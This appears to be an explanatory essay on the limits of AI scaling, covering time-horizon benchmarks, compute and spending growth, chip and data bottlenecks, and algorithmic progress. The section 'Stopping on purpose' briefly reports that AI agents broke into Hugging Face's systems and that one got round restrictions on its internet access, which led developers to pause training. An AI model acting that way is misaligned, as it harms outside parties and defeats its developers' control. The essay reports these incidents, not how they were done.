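The proof in *General agents contain world models* that a capable enough agent must encode a world model also gives a minimum for the model's accuracy, which rises with the number of stages in the agent's goals. Let P be the true probability that an action has some result, and n the largest number of stages in a goal. Suppose the agent's success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. The error in its estimate of P is then at most

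√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a stuck drawer opens on half of all pulls, and an agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 stages, then P and δ are both 0.5 and the error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1. The agent's behaviour must therefore encode a probability between 40% and 60% that the drawer opens. With 401 stages, the error is at most 0.05.

Four times as many stages therefore require twice the accuracy. An agent that learned the probability by counting would need four times as many examples, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of stages, n. For an agent that hardly ever falls short of the best possible, the error bound can shrink as 1/n. The number of examples then grows as the square of the number of stages, which is faster but still not exponential.

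The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the drawer comes off its rails once in a thousand pulls, the same agent with 101 stages could be wrong by 0.006, six times the true probability, so it may have learned nothing about the danger. The bound requires the error to be smaller than the probability only at about 4,000 stages. An agent must therefore learn about rarer events to handle longer tasks, and rarer events take more data to observe.

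The agent has to learn such probabilities for every relevant situation, and the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of interacting parts. The resources needed could still grow exponentially for this reason, unless the agent finds structure that lets it treat many situations alike. The paper therefore concludes, pessimistically, that training an agent to handle a wide range of long real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. But the theorem gives only the accuracy needed, not the compute needed to reach it. An agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model at all.

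*World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that real agents also don't perform equally well on all goals, and derives guarantees for particular parts of an environment instead. In the original paper's experiment, an agent in an artificial world of 20 states failed completely at some goals, but the average error in its world model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as it mastered longer goals.

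### How METR measures long tasks

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, not the agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

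METR then runs each agent about six times on every task and fits a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time a human takes. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

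Horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the period. The figures in this table come from the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer, while those of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter, so the trend became steeper without any change in the models. Nguyen and Fithian also find that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

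The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain. METR first estimated them at 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later, on the same set of tasks, at about 55 and 20. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from a quarter to more than a third, and Ord's prediction of 0.32 falls between the two. METR (2026) cautions that the two horizons aren't fully independent estimates because both come from one curve with two parameters, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

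Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent completes nearly all of them, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail, so its estimated horizon depends on a handful of tasks and the shape of the fitted curve.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

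Results from inside AI companies are lower as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own research work. He finds 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert might take as little as a tenth of the time. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the extrapolated horizons would be three or four times as long.

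### What it costs to double the horizon

Comparing growth rates gives a rough idea of how much more compute longer tasks take. Suppose effective compute, which combines physical compute with gains from better algorithms, grows 15-fold a year. If horizons grow eightfold a year, they double three times, and each doubling goes with about 2.5 times the effective compute (the cube root of 15). If horizons grow only 3.6-fold a year, each doubling goes with about 4.3 times the effective compute.

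These increases in compute are far smaller than the scaling laws for loss might suggest. Under the simple formula, doubling the horizon means halving the errors per step. If step errors fell only as compute to the power 0.05, each doubling would take a million times the compute. An increase of 2.5 to 4.3 times per doubling implies an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.8.

The gap suggests that the loss is a poor guide to how often an agent makes a mistake that matters, since much of the loss comes from uncertainty about wording. But this is only a comparison of two trends, and several other things changed over the same years.

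One was reinforcement learning, which developers expanded very quickly from a small base. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the acceleration may be a one-time gain that puts horizons less than a year ahead of the older trend. If so, the figure of 2.5 is too low for the long run.

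Agents also gained tools and began to spend more compute on each task. *Think Fast* (2026) removed much of this effect by making models answer without writing out any reasoning. Those models' time horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 for METR's agents. By the same calculation as before, each 373-day doubling came with about 16 times the effective compute. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, and the slower trend has since sped up. The median forecast in *Think Fast* was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

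Models may have improved most on the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, and that most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems, which companies train for anyway. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own research grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is typical of real work, each doubling of the length of task models can handle there takes more resources than the benchmark suggests.

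AI systems now help develop their successors, which further weakens the link between compute and progress. METR investigated Anthropic's research and found that scores for Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup.

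### The cost of a single run

Longer tasks also cost more per attempt. A simple agent sends the whole record of its work back through the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps processes about 5 million tokens, while a run ten times as long processes about 500 million, a hundred times as many. Developers can reduce the cost by storing earlier calculations for reuse or by replacing old parts of the record with a summary.

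*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens even though each decision is simple. At five dollars per million tokens, a run would cost over $100. Repeated failures add to the cost because they can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

So far, agents have often been cheap compared with people. In METR's original 2025 study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have. But that figure excludes failed runs. At a 50% success rate, a company pays for two runs on average to get one good result, and someone has to check which runs succeeded.

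For tasks much longer than an agent's half-life, the amount of work the agent must do depends mostly on how often that work can be checked. If the failure rate is constant and only the finished task can be checked, each further half-life doubles the expected number of attempts. The number of partial runs grows only in proportion to the task's length if the agent can check its work after every half-life and redo just the part that failed. Such frequent checks aren't possible for some tasks, such as an experiment that takes two years to give a result.

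## How long can the resources keep growing?

If each step of progress multiplies the resources needed by k, and the resources available grow g-fold a year, then a step takes

years per step = ln k / ln g

Steps arrive at a steady pace as long as the growth rate g stays the same, and further apart once it falls. Under Kaplan's scaling law, for example, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times the training compute. Developers wait 8.6 years for that if compute grows 5-fold a year, and about 20 years if it grows 2-fold.

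| Growth per year | Comparable to | A tenfold increase takes | A million-fold increase takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | the largest training runs since 2020 | 1.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | the supply of new AI chips since 2024 | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.4-fold | cheaper hardware on a fixed budget | 6.8 years | 41 years |

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The figure of 5 is from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI that tracks what goes into AI. It covers the period since 2020 and has a 90% range of 4 to 6. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run.

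Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the trend has held since then, the record in November 2026 is about 4 × 10²⁷, but the leading companies don't publish the figure for their newest models. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* charts the record up to August 2026 and shows it still growing exponentially. But the chart uses Epoch's estimates, so it isn't independent evidence, and those estimates are uncertain for models whose figures are undisclosed.

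The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Training runs outpaced this partly because their duration grew about 1.4-fold a year. The largest runs must also have used a growing share of the world's chips, or used them more efficiently.

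The growth in chip supply has two parts as well. A common estimate is that the computing power a dollar buys improves about 1.4-fold a year, which leaves about 1.8-fold for higher spending. The whole thing then splits up roughly like this:

| What grows | Growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.4-fold | the physics of chips |
| Spending on AI chips | 1.8-fold | revenue and outside funding |
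| Length of the largest runs | 1.4-fold | about a year |
| Share of chips in one run, or efficiency of use | 1.4-fold | 100% |

The product of these figures is about 5. The bottom figure is what remains after the others, and the periods don't match exactly, so the split is only a rough guide. Only the improvement in computing power per dollar can continue on a fixed budget.

Training runs could reach a year around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Much longer runs make little sense while hardware is improving quickly. If a competitor starts a year later with five times the computing power, it catches up in three months. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers build larger clusters faster or connect more of them.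 Google and OpenAI have already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

Leading AI companies can't increase their share of the world's chips forever. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories, which has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand faster than the world total. A company that holds an eighth of the total and doubles its share every year would have all of it in three years, and could then grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch adds that speeding up production to compensate would require dramatic economic changes, because the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

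### Who pays?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived equipment in 2025. They planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported, and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

AI revenue is much smaller but also growing fast. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. If both reports are right, their combined annualised revenue is less than a fifth of what the four giants planned to spend.

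That comparison is too harsh, because the equipment lasts for years and has many other users. Spread over five years, the four companies' $725 billion comes to $145 billion a year, close to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But that figure excludes electricity, staff and interest, and next year's purchases will probably be larger.

Anthropic's finances look healthier. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, and OpenAI's 3-fold. On these figures, Anthropic's revenue more than covers its compute, so at least one company's sales have so far grown fast enough to pay for exponentially growing compute.

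The four companies can't keep increasing their spending by 77% a year. At that rate, they would pass 5% of current world economic output (around $120 trillion a year) in 2030 and all of it in about nine years. They will have to slow down well before then, and how soon depends on how much they earn from AI.

A company may also decide that a bigger model isn't worth what it costs to run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the model's retirement two months later and shut it down in July. Some paying ChatGPT users kept access for longer. OpenAI told developers that a cheaper model, GPT-4.1, performed about as well on many tasks.

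### Electricity, chips and memory

In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 800,000 American homes. If the largest site doubled every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts in 2030, or 3% of the electricity the United States generates today. So the country would have enough electricity for a single training run, although other data centres need power too. Getting that much power to one place in time is harder, since companies wait years for gas turbines and transmission lines. Spreading a run over several sites helps if the connections between them are fast enough.

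Chip production also takes years to expand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory those chips use. Epoch AI reported in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. As long as the shortage lasts, part of any extra spending will go toward higher prices instead of more computing power.

Researchers disagree about how much better chips can get. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors stop shrinking at about the size of a silicon atom. In its model, graphics chips of the current kind reach their limit between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. That is about 1.5 to 15 times the speed of Nvidia's H100, from 2022, which performs about 0.7 × 10¹⁴. AI developers can get further gains from numbers with fewer bits and from specialised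 circuits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could still improve about 100-fold within today's approach, and about a million-fold before it nears the limits of physics. At 1.4-fold a year, a 100-fold improvement would take almost 14 years.

### Running out of text

The best use of extra training compute is to increase parameters and text in about equal proportion, so if compute grows 5-fold a year, text should grow about 2.2-fold. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion. If a developer started from that amount and increased it 2.2-fold a year, it would need all 300 trillion in less than three years. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that developers can train a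 model on the same text about four times with little loss of benefit, which would add nearly two more years.

In 2023 a shortage of training data looked like the biggest obstacle. Patel (2023) wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between an imaginary sceptic and believer. The sceptic extrapolates scaling laws and concludes that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times as much data as developers have. (Training compute alone would take 12 years to grow from Grok 4's level to 10³⁵ operations, at 5-fold a year.) The believer replies that models could generate their own training data. Patel himself gave scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, a 70% chance of producing general AI by 2040, but thought it would fail if synthetic data didn't work.

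OpenAI's o1 and its successors made it much harder to argue, as the sceptic also does, that nobody has shown reinforcement learning raising a model's underlying abilities. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. These solutions contain full chains of reasoning, which people seldom write down.

Working code can also be turned into training data. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has a model insert a bug into working code and uses the original code as the answer. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes how his team later stopped inserting bugs. They pointed a model to a random function in correct code, told it there was a bug somewhere, and trained another model on whatever improvements it made. A thousand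 functions can therefore yield thousands of examples without anybody writing a bug report. The team used 32 graphics chips at first, and later 96.

But their examples came from a stronger model. The model trained on them could match or beat the stronger one on a particular company's code, but that doesn't show a leading model can keep improving in the same way. To improve leading models, developers build practice environments, such as imitation websites or software projects with automatic tests, where the model learns from its own attempts. They can make more of these wherever a computer can score the result. Dettmers thinks data from the physical world is too expensive to collect.

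### "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers made the best-known case that computing power is about to stop growing usefully. He begins with the difficulty of moving data. A chip must fetch two numbers before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors make the multiplication more efficient, but numbers stored further away are harder to fetch, and a larger memory is further away on average.

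*Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (Dettmers, 2023) gives a simplified example in which a chip multiplies two 32 × 32 tables of numbers. This takes 504 clock cycles with ordinary circuits and 235 with tensor cores, which are circuits built for such multiplications. Of those 235 cycles, 200 are spent fetching the numbers from main memory and 34 moving them closer to the circuits. The multiplication itself takes only one, so faster arithmetic could save at most one more cycle.

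In the 2025 essay, Dettmers claims that graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements. They introduced tensor cores and faster memory, and shortened the numbers the chips compute with from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. He expects that in 2026 or 2027 companies will run out of ways to improve how they connect chips within racks and data centres.

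He argues that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, and that cheaper chips used to supply them, so companies got steady gains for roughly steady increases in spending. If chips stop getting cheaper, spending itself has to grow exponentially. In the formula, g on a fixed budget falls to 1 and ln g to zero, so a fixed budget never reaches the next step. He concluded that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

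His account of the history is doubtful. Epoch found that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, so companies were spending exponentially more long before he thinks they had to. They have evidently been able to do that for a decade and a half, but they started from budgets the size of a university laboratory's, and they can't repeat the same increase from $725 billion.

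His conclusion about general AI also depends on a demanding definition. He counts only a system that can do everything humans do, including physical work, so one that did all office work but no plumbing wouldn't qualify. He thinks most robots that could do the remaining jobs would be too expensive to be worth building.

### The case for unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for Together AI, a company that rents out computing power, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. He points out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the rest. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not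 yet reflect the newest clusters, which have over 100,000 chips each.

Raising chip use from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, equal to one year's growth at the recent rate. Raising it to a more realistic 50% would equal about seven months' growth. Chips stand idle partly because they are waiting for data, the problem Dettmers complains about. In 2023 he put tensor-core use at 45% to 65% for training runs the size of GPT-3's. If that range is comparable with the 20% figure, use has fallen as arithmetic has become faster, as he would expect.

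They debated the question again in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. By then they agreed on a good deal, including that AI agents had become very useful for programming.

Evidence from the year since favours Fu more than Dettmers. The supply of new computing power was still growing 2.5-fold a year in October. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in 2024, with no sign of the plateau that Dettmers suspected. HotHardware reported that Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin chips in August. According to Nvidia's specifications, each can read about 22 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8 for the previous generation. Dettmers had allowed for better memory, but this is a large improvement in what he considers the bottleneck.

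He also suggested that small developers such as China's Z.ai might overtake the leaders with far fewer chips. In October Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best openly available model for cybersecurity, close to the leading closed models but still six or seven months behind them.

None of this fully refutes him. His two years don't end until December 2027, and recent gains may have come more from reinforcement learning and better software than from larger training runs, whose size the companies keep secret.

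### Forecasts of a slowdown

Earlier warnings came too soon. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) predicted that the need for computing power would quickly hold the field back, and the 2022 revision kept that prediction. But the computing power used in the largest known training run has grown about 1,600-fold since GPT-3 in 2020. The paper also noted that deep learning's computing needs were growing faster than theory requires, so better methods might exist.

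Growth in compute has slowed before without stopping. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how long such growth could continue. Growth has since slowed to around 5-fold a year, and models have continued to improve.

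Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The believer in Patel's debate thought companies could afford that increase for less than 1% of world output. Training compute would need to grow only about threefold a year from Grok 4 to reach that level by the end of 2030, so the forecast could come true even if growth slows considerably.

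Toby Ord wrote in the forum discussion of his essays on scaling that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to think so is that reinforcement learning no longer uses only a tiny share of a model's training compute. When it used 1%, a company could increase it tenfold by raising total compute by 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times the total compute.

If growth in compute slowed, AI would take longer to become capable of longer tasks, and the delay would depend on how much algorithmic progress slowed too. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), assume that companies need compute to discover better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven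 years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend predicts.

The difference this assumption makes is easy to work out. Suppose that time horizons double every four months while compute grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms make it go three times as far. If compute growth then falls, the new doubling times are:

| Compute grows | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
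| 2.5-fold a year | 5.4 months | 7 months |
| 1.4-fold a year | 7.5 months | 19 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the length of tasks grows exponentially. A month has about 20 working days, so going from a day's work to a month's takes 4.3 doublings. That is less than a year and a half if the length doubles every four months, and nearly seven years if it doubles every 19 months.

### Stopping on purpose

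In 2026 some of the largest developers also held back training they had the chips and money for. In August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests.

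These pauses were short compared with the trends. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it grows about 6% in two weeks. Chip makers also keep delivering chips during a pause, so a company can later use the extra hardware to make up some of the lost training. By 17 November, Epoch AI had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

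## Can better algorithms replace brute force?

A developer that can't get more computing power can look for a training method that needs less. Some new methods cut the compute needed for any given result by a constant factor. Others raise the scaling exponent, so each further improvement in performance multiplies the compute needed by a smaller factor.

### A lower price or a gentler slope

Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times the training compute. A method that gets the same results with a tenth of the compute would reduce that to about 100,000 times today's compute. But the tenfold saving applies only once, and the next halving would again take a million times more compute.

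Suppose a different method is no better at today's scale but raises the exponent to 0.10. Each halving then multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/0.10), or about a thousand. The table gives the compute needed as a multiple of today's.

| Halvings of the loss | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.05, ten times as efficient | Exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ | 10³ |
| 2 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10⁶ |
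| 3 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁹ |

Repeated constant-factor gains can also become large. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they will be a million times as efficient after 12.6 years. If physical compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a million-fold increase takes 5.1 years rather than the 8.6 it would take with physical compute alone. Better algorithms can therefore replace much of the brute force, provided that the discoveries continue and don't themselves depend on more compute.

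### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute older and newer models took to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted DeepMind's formula for the loss, but multiplied each model's parameter count and amount of training text by factors that grow exponentially with the year. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain per year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 14 months.

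Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts many tests on one scale of capability and finds a gain of about sixfold a year, again with wide uncertainty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on models released between 2023 and 2025.

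| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 12.6 |
| Scores across many tests | 6-fold | 7.7 |
| Catching up with earlier models, low estimate | 16-fold | 5.0 |
| Catching up with earlier models, high estimate | 60-fold | 3.4 |

The lowest of these figures covers only the first stage of training, while the MIRI figures include reinforcement learning and other later stages. All of them measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. A company that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable, and it can train its model on a stronger model's answers. The leading company has neither advantage, so a 60-fold gain in catching up doesn't mean that the best models improve as if their compute had grown 60-fold.

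The MIRI figures may be too high even for catching up. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and test questions can leak into the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute when they run, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

The credit given to better algorithms also depends on the target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes them look unimportant, because old methods could soon reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, an old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so the new method gets nearly all the credit.

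Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data instead of better algorithms. Better data would still save compute, but none of these estimates include the cost of paying experts to write good examples.

### Gains that need scale

If better algorithms cut compute by the same factor at every scale, a university could benefit from them as much as Google. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern features one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the modern features cut compute by less than half. Multiplying the individual gains suggested a total gain of about 22-fold over the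 LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured total was only about 8-fold.

They then trained each kind of network at a range of sizes to find its scaling exponent.

| Network | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the loss above its floor |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Transformer with features from around 2017 | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

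Replacing the LSTM with the transformer therefore changed the slope, while the features added since 2017 hardly changed it. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Extrapolating to 2023 compute gives an advantage of 352-fold.

Including the other changes they considered, Gundlach's team could account for a 3,360-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from the transformer and DeepMind's discovery that developers should train on more text per parameter. The benefit of both changes depends on scale.

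The researchers extrapolated a long way, from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters to tens of thousands of times as much compute. The total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were a quarter larger. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time, this added almost nothing to their estimate of progress. But their data came from published models that differed in many ways at once, so a controlled experiment is better evidence on this point.

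The experiment also shows that any yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger version of the same transformer design every year, with no new ideas. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but not at all compared with the previous year's transformer. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore be growth in compute counted a second time, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

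Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept increasing the scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

Choosing better data might also change the slope. Ben Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that with a good enough way of ranking examples and dropping redundant ones, error can fall exponentially as the dataset grows, faster than any power law. In practice the gains have been much smaller. In a large 2024 comparison, one carefully filtered collection of web text reportedly cut the compute needed tenfold, but most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. These results look more like constant-factor gains than a change in the exponent.

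There is good evidence for one large change of slope in language models, in 2017. In Gundlach's experiments, the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) made almost no difference to the slope.

### What the brain shows

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. By age 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is more than 200,000 times as many words. As LeCun says, children also learn from what they see, but children born blind still learn to talk.

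The brain may also need less computation. A common guess is that it does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Over 20 years that comes to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4. If the guess is roughly right, today's training methods are far from the best possible.

The usual reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution, which did much of the learning in advance. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, so perhaps we should compare a child's upbringing with only the last stage of a model's training.

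Evolution can't have passed on very much detailed knowledge, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That could hold about 375 million 16-bit parameters, a quarter as many as GPT-2 has, and only some of the genome concerns the brain. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. They must mostly supply a plan for growing a brain that learns well, which is an inductive bias.

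That bias is useful far beyond the conditions in which it evolved. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to the argument that intelligence is always specialised for a particular environment. It accepts that no mind could do well in every conceivable world, but notes that people can function on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it. Natural selection didn't prepare them for algebra or driving either.

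The brain is therefore strong evidence that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but it doesn't show how long engineers will take to find a comparable method, or whether they can find one without a search that uses as much computation as evolution did. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes this as a gap in many forecasts of very rapid progress, which assume that AI systems will first automate AI research and then discover how to learn as efficiently as people do.

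### When ideas get harder to find

Whether automated research would lead to runaway progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model in economics, in which

growth rate of A ∝ Lᵝ¹ / Aᵝ²

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and L is research effort. The exponent β1 measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β2 measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If both are 1, an industry that has doubled the efficiency of its algorithms needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

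Ideas seem to get harder to find in most fields. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) looked at classical algorithms, such as those for sorting and searching. Researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known in the 1970s, and the rate fell in later decades. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical best, and for others researchers may have used up the easy ideas.

AI differs from most industries because its products can do some of the research that improves them. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find even better algorithms. Cunningham's team asks whether this loop could keep speeding up without more human researchers or compute.

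They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that β1 and β2 are about equal. The loop then sustains itself if doubling efficiency at least doubles the effective research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, so each point must add about 15% to research effort, compounded continuously. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

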